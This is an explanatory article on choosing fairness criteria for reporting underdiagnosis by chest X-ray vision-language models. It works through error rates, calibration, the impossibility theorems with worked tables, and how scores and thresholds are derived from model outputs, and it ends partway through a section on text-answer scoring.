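# Choosing a fairness criterion for reporting underdiagnosis by chest X-ray vision-language models

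## Missed disease, base rates and the measures that compare groups

A chest X-ray vision-language model learns from X-ray images paired with radiologists' reports, and a user can then ask it about a finding in ordinary words. Such a model can flag disease in a healthy patient or call a sick patient free of disease. The second error is underdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that models trained on images and disease labels underdiagnosed some groups of patients more often than others, and vision-language models may do the same. Researchers compare the groups by false-negative rate, calibration or predictive value, but for the same model, a group that fares worse on one measure can fare better on another.

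Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider a missed disease potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis. A patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician, who may catch the mistake from other symptoms and tests, but a patient the software wrongly labels healthy may get treatment later or not at all.

### The models and where their output enters care

CheXzero is a typical example. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, trained it on 377,110 image-report pairs from a Boston hospital, without labels showing which images had which disease. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and report belong together and less similar when they don't. To check an image for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus),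 the user supplies the phrases "consolidation" and "no consolidation", and the software compares how well each fits the image to produce a score between 0 and 1. Averaged over five findings, CheXzero's performance did not differ significantly from that of three radiologists. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, later used it for most of their underdiagnosis tests. *SentZero* (2026) still uses this approach and learns from the same images and reports.

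Other models reply in text. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) audits eight such systems, all with publicly available weights, on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One of them answered Yes whatever the image. Other systems draft the report. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave one from the company Aidoc a "breakthrough" designation, a status for promising devices that does not yet permit their sale. The feature would cover more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026) in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. It was still investigational at the end of November (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026).

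A model's output can enter care at four points, and a missed disease harms the patient differently at each. Most of the evidence on these uses is about chest X-ray software in general, so it applies to vision-language models only by analogy.

The boldest use of this software is to rule out disease by reporting an X-ray as normal without a radiologist looking at it. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, describe why this appeals in the UK, which is about 30% short of radiologists. One product, from Oxipit, has European approval for this use, but UK law currently forbids it because a human operator has to sign the report. To keep misses rare, developers set these systems to label an X-ray abnormal on slight evidence. In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, the software caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but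 recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. If it misses a disease, nobody can catch the error until the patient comes back or someone audits the normal reports.

Software can also order the worklist so that a radiologist reads suspicious images first. FDA's *Product Classification* describes such a device as one that identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for clinicians to review. If the software misses disease, the patient waits longer for a report, and how much that matters depends on the rest of the pathway. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 93,326 X-rays in five English hospital trusts, with prioritisation switched on or off at random by day. Prioritisation cut the median wait for a report from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and patients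 with lung cancer were diagnosed no sooner. A longer wait for a report probably does little harm in a pathway like that one, but it could do a good deal of harm in an emergency department.

As a second reader, the software analyzes an image that a clinician also reads. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) used simulated cases to study whether an alert would help emergency physicians catch cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) that they had missed. The software's own misses do harm mainly when the physician misses the same case or takes the absence of an alert as reassurance. A product that the FDA cleared in September 2026 also supports human readers, by marking four categories of abnormality. It runs on a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers adapt to many tasks, according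 to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

Finally, the software may output a probability and leave the decision to someone else. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* describes a commercial program, qXR, that produces probability scores for 22 abnormalities. At the hospital in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, the software scored each finding from 1 to 100 and marked anything above 50 as positive, but the researchers could not access scores of 50 or below. They could therefore count errors at the manufacturer's threshold but could not check calibration. Whichever fairness criterion a hospital prefers, it can report only the measures that the vendor's available outputs allow it to calculate.

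### One table of 1,000 patients

All the error rates in this field are calculated from a table with four cells. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have some finding, say pneumonia, so the base rate is 10%. This is realistic, as *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for the share of chest X-rays that show disease. The model scores every image and classifies it as positive when the score reaches the decision threshold.

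| | Has the finding | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model calls negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The columns separate patients who are ill from those who are healthy. The model misses 20 of the 100 ill patients, so the false-negative rate (FNR) is 20%. It flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 10%.

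The rows group the same patients by the model's prediction. Of the 170 patients predicted positive, 80 have pneumonia, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 47%. Of the 830 predicted negative, 20 have pneumonia, so the false omission rate is 2.4%.

The 20 missed patients are the numerator in two of these figures. They make up 20% of the people with pneumonia (the FNR) and 2.4% of the people the model called negative (the false omission rate). Both rates describe underdiagnosis. The FNR is the chance that the model misses a person who has pneumonia, and the false omission rate is the chance that a person it called negative has pneumonia. A clinician with a negative result needs the false omission rate, because nobody knows yet whether the patient has pneumonia.

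In symbols, let Y be 1 for a patient who has the finding and 0 otherwise, S the model's score, τ the threshold, and Ŷ the model's call, which is 1 when S ≥ τ. Read the upright bar as "among patients with":

- FNR = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1), among the ill
- FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), among the healthy
- PPV = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), among those called positive
- False omission rate = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0), among those called negative

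### Criteria for comparing groups

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these quantities to be equal in every group G. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual criteria.

Equalised odds requires both error rates to match. For any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

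Equal opportunity requires only half of this, either equal FNR (y = 1) or equal FPR (y = 0). The underdiagnosis gap, the difference in FNR between two groups, measures how far a model is from equal FNR. A model can easily have equal FNR and still be useless. If it answers Yes to every question, like the one in the 2026 audit, its FNR is zero in every group, so its underdiagnosis gap is also zero, but its FPR is 100%.

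Another version of equalised odds uses scores without a threshold. It requires every group to have the same average score among the ill and the same average score among the healthy.

Predictive parity requires equal PPV:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b).

For a disease label, this criterion covers only the patients called positive, so it leaves out every missed patient. Two groups can have the same PPV but very different numbers of patients wrongly cleared. Studying underdiagnosis through predictive values therefore requires comparing false omission rates.

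Calibration within groups concerns the score itself. Among patients in a group who get a score of 0.3, 30% should have the finding, and so on for every score p and every group g:

P(Y = 1 | S = p, G = g) = p.

Calibration does not depend on a threshold. If it fails in only one group, the same score corresponds to a different risk depending on the patient's group. A hospital that applies one threshold to everybody then acts at different levels of true risk without knowing it.

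Ranking performance, or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a random patient with the finding scores higher than a random patient without it. With i drawn from the ill and j from the healthy,

AUROC = P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0),

where a tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Tiu and colleagues report 0.889 for CheXzero as an average over five findings, so in roughly 89 of 100 such pairs the ill patient gets the higher score. Papers on new models usually lead with this measure, and *SentZero* uses it for classification as well. For underdiagnosis it has an obvious gap. Suppose a model gave every patient in one group a score 0.1 too low. The order of patients within the group would not change, and neither would the group's AUROC, but at a common threshold the model could miss many more of the group's ill.

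### The datasets and the "no finding" label

Nearly all the evidence below comes from five public datasets. MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images and their reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its disease labels come from the report text, and researchers obtain race by linking the images to hospital records. CheXpert has 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital and records race. Its labels also come from report text, except in small validation and test sets that radiologists labelled. NIH ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 images from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, with labels extracted from reports and no record of race. PadChest, from Alicante in Spain, has about 160,000 images and no record of race. Physicians labelled 39,053 of the images by hand, and a neural network labelled the rest from the reports. Radiologists labelled every image in VinDr-CXR,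 which comes from two hospitals in Hanoi and does not record race.

This leaves little data for any comparison by race. Only the two American hospital collections allow one, and for most of their images the "truth" in the table above is a label that a program extracted from a radiologist's report. In MIMIC-CXR, race is also missing for around 100,000 X-rays, according to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Only CheXpert's small sets have both race and radiologists' own labels, and the test set that Yang and colleagues used has 666 images.

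The datasets share one label that causes more confusion than any other. "No finding" applies to an image when the report yields no positive disease label. Here a positive call means that the model considers the patient healthy, so a false positive is a missed disease. Write N = 1 − Y for a patient who truly has no finding and N̂ = 1 − Ŷ for the model's call of "no finding". Then

FPR for "no finding" = P(N̂ = 1 | N = 0) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1) = FNR for disease.

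The predictive values turn over in the same way. The false discovery rate is one minus the PPV, the share of positive calls that are wrong. For "no finding" it is P(N = 0 | N̂ = 1), the chance that a patient whom the model calls healthy is ill, and that is the false omission rate for disease. With the invented patients:

| For the disease label | Who forms the denominator | Value | The same figure for "no finding" |
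|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 100 ill | 20% | FPR |
| FPR | 900 healthy | 10% | FNR |
| False omission rate | 830 called negative | 2.4% | False discovery rate |
| PPV | 170 called positive | 47% | One minus the false omission rate |

Calibration and AUROC survive the switch unchanged, as long as the score for "no finding" is one minus the score for disease.

Predictive parity concerns false alarms when the label is pneumonia, but people wrongly cleared when the label is "no finding". This difference in labels also explains why Yang and colleagues measure underdiagnosis by FNR for individual diseases and by FPR for "no finding". A high FPR for Black patients may mean missed disease in one paper and overdiagnosis in another, so a reader comparing them should check the label first.

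The correspondence is exact only when "no finding" means that the disease in question is absent and nothing more. In practice, it means that every disease on a list is absent. If a patient has both a pneumothorax and fluid around the lung, and the model detects only the fluid, that is a false negative for pneumothorax but no error on "no finding". As Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out, the list also differs between the NIH data and the other two collections they used.

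Base rates for this label can also differ widely between groups. Zhang and colleagues report that in MIMIC-CXR, 63% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 are labelled "no finding", against 23% for patients over 80. Some disease is therefore recorded for 37% of images in the younger group and 77% in the older. The difference by race is smaller, with 44% of images from Black patients and 35% of those from White patients labelled "no finding". Pneumothorax is recorded for 1.8% of images from Black patients and 4.0% of those from White patients.

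Such differences directly affect the predictive values. If 200 of the 1,000 invented patients had pneumonia instead of 100, and the model's FNR stayed at 20% and its FPR at 10%, the PPV would rise from 47% to 67% and the false omission rate from 2.4% to 5.3%.

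## What the impossibility theorems forbid and what they allow

When the base rate in the invented group of 1,000 doubled, both predictive values changed although the error rates stayed the same. The impossibility theorems build on the same arithmetic. They grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable in both groups. Both claims were correct, because the base rates differed: 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when base rates differ, a label that is equally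 reliable in both groups must produce some difference in error rates.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) says that researchers studying educational and employment tests ran into similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. Much of the present confusion comes from mixing up theorems about scores with theorems about yes-or-no calls.

### Calibration and equal average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ask three things of a score at once:

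- calibration within groups
- the same average score among the ill in both groups
- the same average score among the healthy in both groups

Together, the two conditions on averages are the threshold-free version of equalised odds. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same base rate or the score is perfect, meaning 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one.

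The proof is short. From here on, p is a group's base rate and s is a value of the score. If a fraction s of the patients with score s are ill, and this holds for every s, then the scores in a group add up to the number of ill patients. The group's average score is therefore p. Now let y be the average score among the ill and x the average among the healthy, which by assumption are the same in groups A and B. Then

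p_A = p_A × y + (1 − p_A) × x

p_B = p_B × y + (1 − p_B) × x

and subtracting one line from the other gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (y − x).

If the base rates are equal, both sides are zero and the equation doesn't constrain x or y. If they differ, y − x must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

This proof does not depend on how the score was produced, so the theorem applies to a radiologist's probability estimates as well as to a model's. The only part of calibration it uses is that the average score equals the base rate. Smola and Smola point out that a weaker condition is enough. If the average score were too high by the same amount in both groups, that amount would cancel in the subtraction and y − x would still have to be 1.

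Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example in which more women than men carry a disease. Any imperfect test that estimates the probability that someone is a carrier must then have at least one of three defects: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, its average score for healthy people is higher in one sex than the other, or its average score for carriers is higher in one sex than the other.

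Real scores never meet such conditions exactly, so there is also an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates lie within f(ε) of each other or the average score among the ill is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does, so the conflict does not disappear as soon as one allows a very small error. But the bound is loose. With ε at 1%, f(ε) is 0.105, so the approximate theorem does not apply to two groups with base rates of 20% and 10%.

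### Predictive value and the two error rates

Chouldechova's theorem is about calls, and it follows from counting. Take a group of N patients. The number of ill patients the model finds is N × p × (1 − FNR), and the number of false alarms is N × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every ill patient found. Therefore

N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

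and dividing by N × (1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The 1,000 patients from the previous section confirm it: 100/900 × 90/80 × 0.8 is 10%, the FPR in that table.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The odds of being ill, p/(1 − p), are higher in the group with more disease, so that group's FPR is higher in the same proportion. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues state for chest X-rays that, when base rates differ, the FNR, the FPR and the false discovery rate cannot all be equal across groups unless the classifier is right about everyone. However, a model that never gives a false positive can also equalize all three, even if it misses 20% of the ill in each group, because its PPV is 100% and its FPR is zero in both.

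The size of the forced difference depends on the finding. In MIMIC-CXR, the base rate of pneumothorax is 1.8% for Black patients and 4.0% for White patients, so a model with an FNR of 20% and a PPV of 50% in both groups would have FPRs of 1.5% and 3.3%. The difference is much larger for disease of any kind, which is recorded in 37% of images from the youngest adults and 77% of those from patients over 80. A model with an FNR of 20% and a PPV of 90% in both groups would have an FPR of 5% for the youngest adults and 30% for patients over 80.

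In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the theorem matters less in practice than people commonly think, because practitioners seldom need exact equality. A difference in FPR of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. Using algebra and experiments on five datasets, they found that many models can satisfy all three equalities within a small margin, even when base rates differ moderately. The pneumothorax example would fall within a tolerance of 2 points, but the comparison by age would exceed one of 10. When rates are small, however, a tolerance in percentage points can allow large relative differences. In the pneumothorax example, healthy White patients would get false alarms at more than twice the rate of healthy Black patients.

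Conversely, the same equation means that if the error rates are equal, the predictive values have to differ. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) show this with invented parole data in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*.

*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* reports that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, a difference in prevalence affects the PPV strongly and the negative predictive value (one minus the false omission rate) only modestly. A modest change can still matter for underdiagnosis. In the example of 1,000 patients, it meant that the share of cleared patients who were ill more than doubled.

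### Calibration with one equal error rate

Kleinberg and colleagues left open when a calibrated score can satisfy just one of the two conditions on averages. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, took up this question. They define error rates that use the score itself instead of a threshold:

- generalised FNR = the average of 1 − S among the ill
- generalised FPR = the average of S among the healthy

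An ill patient with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.3 of a miss. If the model outputs only 0 and 1, these rates are the ordinary FNR and FPR.

For a calibrated score, the two generalised rates are tied together. Take 100 patients with a score of 0.3. Thirty of them are ill and each counts as 0.7 of a miss, which makes 21. Seventy are healthy and each counts as 0.3 of a false alarm, which also makes 21. The totals match at every score, because both are s × (1 − s) per patient. Adding up over the whole group gives

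p × generalised FNR = (1 − p) × generalised FPR

or

generalised FNR = (1 − p)/p × generalised FPR.

In a group with a base rate of 20%, the generalised FNR is therefore four times the generalised FPR, and in a group with a base rate of 10% it is nine times. Both groups can have a generalised FNR of 0.36, in which case their generalised FPRs are 0.09 and 0.04. If both rates were equal between the groups, the FNR would have to be both four times and nine times the same FPR, which is possible only if both rates are zero. An imperfect calibrated score can therefore equalise one of the two error rates between these groups, but not both. Pleiss and colleagues prove more generally that such a score can equalise one weighted sum of the two rates, but not two different ones.

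They also show that the relation loosens when calibration is imperfect. If the scores are off by δ on average, the two sides of the first equation can differ by up to 2δ. This leaves a lot of room for rare findings, because solving for the generalised FNR means dividing by the base rate p. If p is 2% and the average calibration error is 0.005, the bound allows the generalised FNR to differ by up to 0.5 from the value the equation gives.

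### What the common summary gets wrong

Medical readers often see the theorems in a shortened form. *Predictably unequal* illustrates them with two groups whose outcome rates are 20% and 30%, and concludes that a test can have "consistent error rates or consistent calibration but not both". The test in the illustration divides patients into a high-risk and a low-risk stratum. For such a test, the conclusion is correct if calibration means that each stratum has the same outcome rate in both groups. Shortening the conclusion further, to the claim that calibration and equal false-negative rates cannot both hold when base rates differ, makes it false.

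Table 1 is a counterexample with 10,000 invented patients in each group.

Table 1. Equal FNR with a calibrated score

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill, called positive | 1,600 | 800 |
| Ill, called negative | 400 | 200 |
| Healthy, called positive | 1,600 | 800 |
| Healthy, called negative | 6,400 | 8,200 |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| PPV | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 20% | 8.9% |
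| False omission rate | 5.9% | 2.4% |

Suppose the model's score is the observed rate of illness: 0.50 for everyone it calls positive, 0.059 for patients it calls negative in A, and 0.024 for those it calls negative in B. This score is calibrated within both groups, and a common threshold such as 0.3 produces the calls in the table. Although the base rates are 20% in A and 10% in B, the model misses the same share of ill patients in both groups and has the same PPV. The groups differ in FPR, as Chouldechova's equation requires, and in false omission rate.

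In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) call the belief that calibration rules out equal error rates a misconception. They attribute it to people applying calibration to the score but equal error rates to the binary predictions made by thresholding the score. The theorem covers only cases where both conditions apply to the same thing.

Still, a calibrated score usually produces unequal false-negative rates. In Table 2 the base rates are unchanged, but the score takes the values 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80 in both groups.

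Table 2. A calibrated score with unequal FNR

| Score | Patients in A | Ill in A | Patients in B | Ill in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7,000 | 350 | 9,000 | 450 |
| 0.30 | 1,500 | 450 | 500 | 150 |
| 0.80 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 500 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the hospital flags every score of 0.30 or above. It flags 3,000 patients in A, of whom 1,650 are ill, and 1,000 in B, of whom 550 are ill, so the PPV is 55% in both groups. The false omission rate is 5% in both. A clinician can therefore interpret a result the same way in either group. But ill patients are much more likely to be missed in B, where the model misses 450 of 1,000 (an FNR of 45%), than in A, where it misses 350 of 2,000 (17.5%). This is because nine in ten of B's patients have the lowest score. Only one in twenty of them is ill, but B has so few ill patients that these make up nearly half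 of the total.

Changing the threshold does not equalize the error rates. Flagging only scores of 0.80 raises the PPV to 80% in both groups but gives FNRs of 40% and 60%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the error rates also differ across the whole range of thresholds.

Some of the gap in Table 2 also arises because the model is worse at telling ill from healthy in B, where its AUROC is 0.76, than in A, where it is 0.86. Unequal base rates don't make this difference in AUROC unavoidable. Petersen and colleagues construct a perfectly calibrated score that has the same AUROC in two groups with base rates of two thirds and one third.

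The equal PPV in Table 2 is also a coincidence, because the flagged patients in each group happen to be split evenly between scores of 0.30 and 0.80. If 800 of B's 1,000 flagged patients had a score of 0.30 and 200 had 0.80, the PPV in B would be 40%, and the score would be just as well calibrated. Chouldechova makes the general point that calibration does not guarantee equal PPV at a threshold. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into calls whose PPV and false omission rate both match between groups. If the scores are miscalibrated by at most ε, the remaining difference in either measure is at most 2ε.

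### Withholding information from one group

Suppose a hospital wants to keep the score in Table 2 calibrated and also equalise the generalised FNR, which is 0.44 in A and 0.61 in B. If nobody can improve the model for B, the only way is to make it worse for A. Pleiss and colleagues describe how to do this without losing calibration. The hospital replaces the score with A's base rate, 0.20, for a randomly chosen share α of A's patients.

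If it did this to everyone in A, the generalised FNR there would be 0.80. Doing it to a share α gives a value in between, in proportion to α, so the share needed is

α = (0.6125 − 0.44375) / (0.80 − 0.44375) = 0.47.

The scores stay calibrated because the substituted score means a 20% chance of illness, and 20% of a random sample of A's patients are ill. The generalised FNR is now 0.61 in both groups. However, the generalised FPR rises from 0.11 to 0.15 in A and stays at 0.07 in B, so the gap between the groups' FPRs roughly doubles.

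Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and it chooses at random which patients get the worse predictions. Another method might distribute the worse predictions differently, but they prove that none can achieve calibration and the equal rate with fewer errors, provided the original scores were the best available.

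Sometimes the method does not work at all. The hospital would have to raise B's generalised FPR in Table 2 from 0.07 to match A's 0.11, but replacing every score in B with the base rate would raise it only to 0.10. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with the COMPAS data. The compromise had little downside in only one of their three experiments, which concerned heart disease in middle-aged and older adults and weighted a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm. The two age groups already had nearly the same weighted error, so there was little to correct, and the compromise did not equalise either kind of error separately.

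A generalised rate is also a poor guide to how many patients a hospital will miss at its own threshold. With a threshold of 0.30, every patient in A whose score the hospital replaced by 0.20 counts as negative, and the ordinary FNR in A rises from 17.5% to 57%, well above the 45% in B. With a threshold of 0.20, the same patients count as positive. The FNR in A falls to 9%, and the model flags more than half of A's healthy patients. A developer could truthfully report equal generalised FNRs in either case. Before the hospital replaced the scores, the two thresholds produced identical calls.

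### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at a threshold

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores, so it does not settle whether calls made from a calibrated score can have equal FNR and equal FPR at one common threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) prove in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that they sometimes can.

Their argument starts from the fact that a set of calls could come from a calibrated score with threshold τ if and only if, in every group, the PPV is at least τ and the false omission rate is below τ. The condition is necessary because the PPV of a calibrated score is the average of the scores at or above the threshold, and the false omission rate is the average of those below it. It is sufficient because, when it holds, one can construct such a score by giving each group's positive calls their PPV and its negative calls their false omission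 rate, as in Table 1.

The remaining step is to find calls that meet this condition and have the same error rates in both groups. Whether any exist depends on the base rates, the threshold and how well the model separates ill patients from healthy ones in each group. More informative data can only make such calls easier to find.

The figures in Table 2 show that a score can be calibrated within both groups and satisfy equalised odds at a common threshold of 0.30, even though the base rates are 20% in A and 10% in B. In B, the FNR is 45% and the FPR is 5%. The model does better in A, so randomly changing some of A's calls can give it the same two rates, with 1,100 ill patients found and 400 false alarms. The PPV is then 73% in A and 55% in B, and the false omission rate is 11% in A and 5% in B. Both PPVs are above 0.30 and both false omission rates are below it, so each patient's score can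 be their group's PPV if their call is positive and its false omission rate if their call is negative.

This is consistent with Chouldechova's theorem because the PPV is no longer equal. A positive call means a 73% chance of disease in A and 55% in B. The model also now misses many more of A's ill patients, 900 instead of 350, with no benefit to B's patients.

The algorithm of Reich and Vijaykumar looks for the pair of equal error rates with the lowest loss, then for the most accurate calibrated scores that produce those rates, which requires some randomisation. When they applied it to the COMPAS scores with a threshold of 0.54, it removed the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants and preserved calibration. In a lending example, they equalised only the share of creditworthy applicants who would get a loan. This raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale,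 and requiring calibration as well did not raise it further.

The usual correction to the common summary is that calibration is incompatible with equality of both error rates. This is therefore true of the generalised rates, but not always of the ordinary rates at a threshold. Equality of both ordinary rates is incompatible with equal PPV unless there are no false alarms.

### Requiring equality and reporting a measure

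These theorems limit which quantities can be equal across groups at the same time, but a developer or hospital can still calculate and publish all of them. Anyone with the four counts for each group can report the FNR, FPR, PPV and false omission rate side by side, and anyone who also has the scores can add calibration. Some of these numbers are redundant, because a reader can use Chouldechova's equation to calculate both predictive values from a group's base rate, FNR and FPR.

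Requiring equality, unlike reporting a difference, changes the model or the threshold and so changes which patients are missed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want equal underdiagnosis rates even where disease is less common in one group, and no theorem rules that out. But a hospital that requires equal rates must accept a difference on another measure, and it may miss more disease in the group that was better off. Setting a separate threshold for each group is one way to equalize the rates, but it has its own drawbacks.

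Meeting a fairness requirement is also weaker evidence that a model is fair than it may seem. Smola and Smola prove that if the two groups' data differ in any way, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate one that is not on it, even when the base rates are equal. In Table 2, a model with a threshold of 0.30 would pass a test of equal PPV, equal false omission rates and calibration within groups. Adding the FNR to the report would show that the model misses 17.5% of ill patients in one group and 45% in the other.

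## Obtaining a score and a threshold from a vision-language model

The theorems assume a score or a yes-or-no call for every patient, but a vision-language model produces neither directly. CheXzero and similar models measure how well an image fits a sentence, and other models write text. Researchers have to convert this output into scores or calls before they can compare groups, and their choices can greatly change the error rates. For one model discussed below, rewording the question changed the FNR from 100% to 0%.

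### Scoring an image with two sentences

To check for pneumonia with CheXzero, Yang and colleagues used the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The software takes CheXzero's list of numbers for the X-ray, v, and its lists for the two sentences, t⁺ and t⁻, and scales all three to length 1.
2. Multiplying v and t⁺ entry by entry and adding up the products gives the similarity s⁺, which lies between −1 and 1. The same operation with t⁻ gives s⁻.
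3. The softmax formula combines the two similarities into one score.

*Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) gives the formula in its simplest form:

score = exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s⁺ − s⁻))).

The score therefore depends only on the difference between the similarities, and it exceeds 0.5 when the image fits the positive sentence better.

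This score is not a probability in the sense that calibration requires, although papers often call it one. The difference between two similarities is at most 2, so this formula can only give scores between 0.12 and 0.88. If 2% of patients have a finding, calibrated scores would have to average 0.02, which is below this range.

Some researchers multiply the similarities by a constant first, which spreads out the scores. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), for example, suggests 5 in a similar formula. If an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, its score is 0.51 without a constant, 0.56 with a constant of 5 and 0.99 with a constant of 100. The constant doesn't change how a single network ranks patients, so AUROC stays the same. The error rates also stay the same if the threshold moves with the scores, but calibration changes substantially.

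CheXzero was trained to match images with their reports, which does not ensure that 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 are ill. To turn the score into a probability, it has to be recalibrated on patients whose diagnosis is known and who are not in the test set. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × d + b))) matches the observed rate of illness, where d is the difference between the similarities. If 8% of patients with a score near 0.51 turn out to have pneumonia, their new score should be about 0.08. Recalibrating on all patients together can still leave the score too low for one group, so it also has to be checked within each group.

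### Choosing the threshold

Researchers usually set the threshold on a validation set, which contains labelled images kept separate from the test set. Setting it on the test set would make the error rates look better than they are. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that CheXzero needs labelled images for this step even though it was trained without labels.

One rule for choosing the threshold is to maximise Youden's J, which is 1 − FNR − FPR. Yang and colleagues did this, as did *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray foundation models. Another is to maximise the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity and so ignores the healthy patients whom the model correctly clears. Tiu and colleagues maximised the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the model's calls and the labels. A hospital can also fix the sensitivity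 in advance, say at 95%, and take the highest threshold that reaches it.

Table 3 applies these rules to the invented group of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

Table 3. Three thresholds for the same scores

| Threshold | Ill patients found | False alarms | FNR | FPR | J | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 270 | 5% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 80 | 90 | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
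| High | 65 | 27 | 35% | 3% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Fixing sensitivity at 95% gives the low threshold, Youden's J gives the middle one, and F1 and MCC both give the high one. The same model misses 5, 20 or 35 of the 100 ill patients, depending on the rule. Yang and colleagues used a different rule for CheXzero than Tiu and colleagues did, so their error rates would not be directly comparable even on the same images.

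Unlike Youden's J, F1 and MCC also depend on the base rate in the validation set. If half of the 1,000 patients were ill and the error rates at each threshold stayed the same, F1 would be slightly higher at the low threshold (0.844) than at the middle one (0.842), and highest there overall. A validation set with extra sick patients can therefore lead to a different threshold, and a very different FNR, than one with the usual proportion.

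A small validation set makes the threshold noisy. CheXpert's, which Tiu and colleagues used, has 200 studies. If 5% of them show a finding, the threshold depends on ten positive studies, and each one missed raises the measured FNR by ten percentage points.

### Getting a score from a model that answers in text

If a model answers only Yes or No, researchers can still calculate its error rates and predictive values, but they cannot draw a calibration curve, which shows the share of ill patients at each score level. With two answers, there are only two such shares, the PPV and the false omission rate. Researchers also have no threshold to adjust if the model misses too much disease.

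Many models do produce a usable score along the way. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of Yes and No as the first token and takes

P(Yes) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

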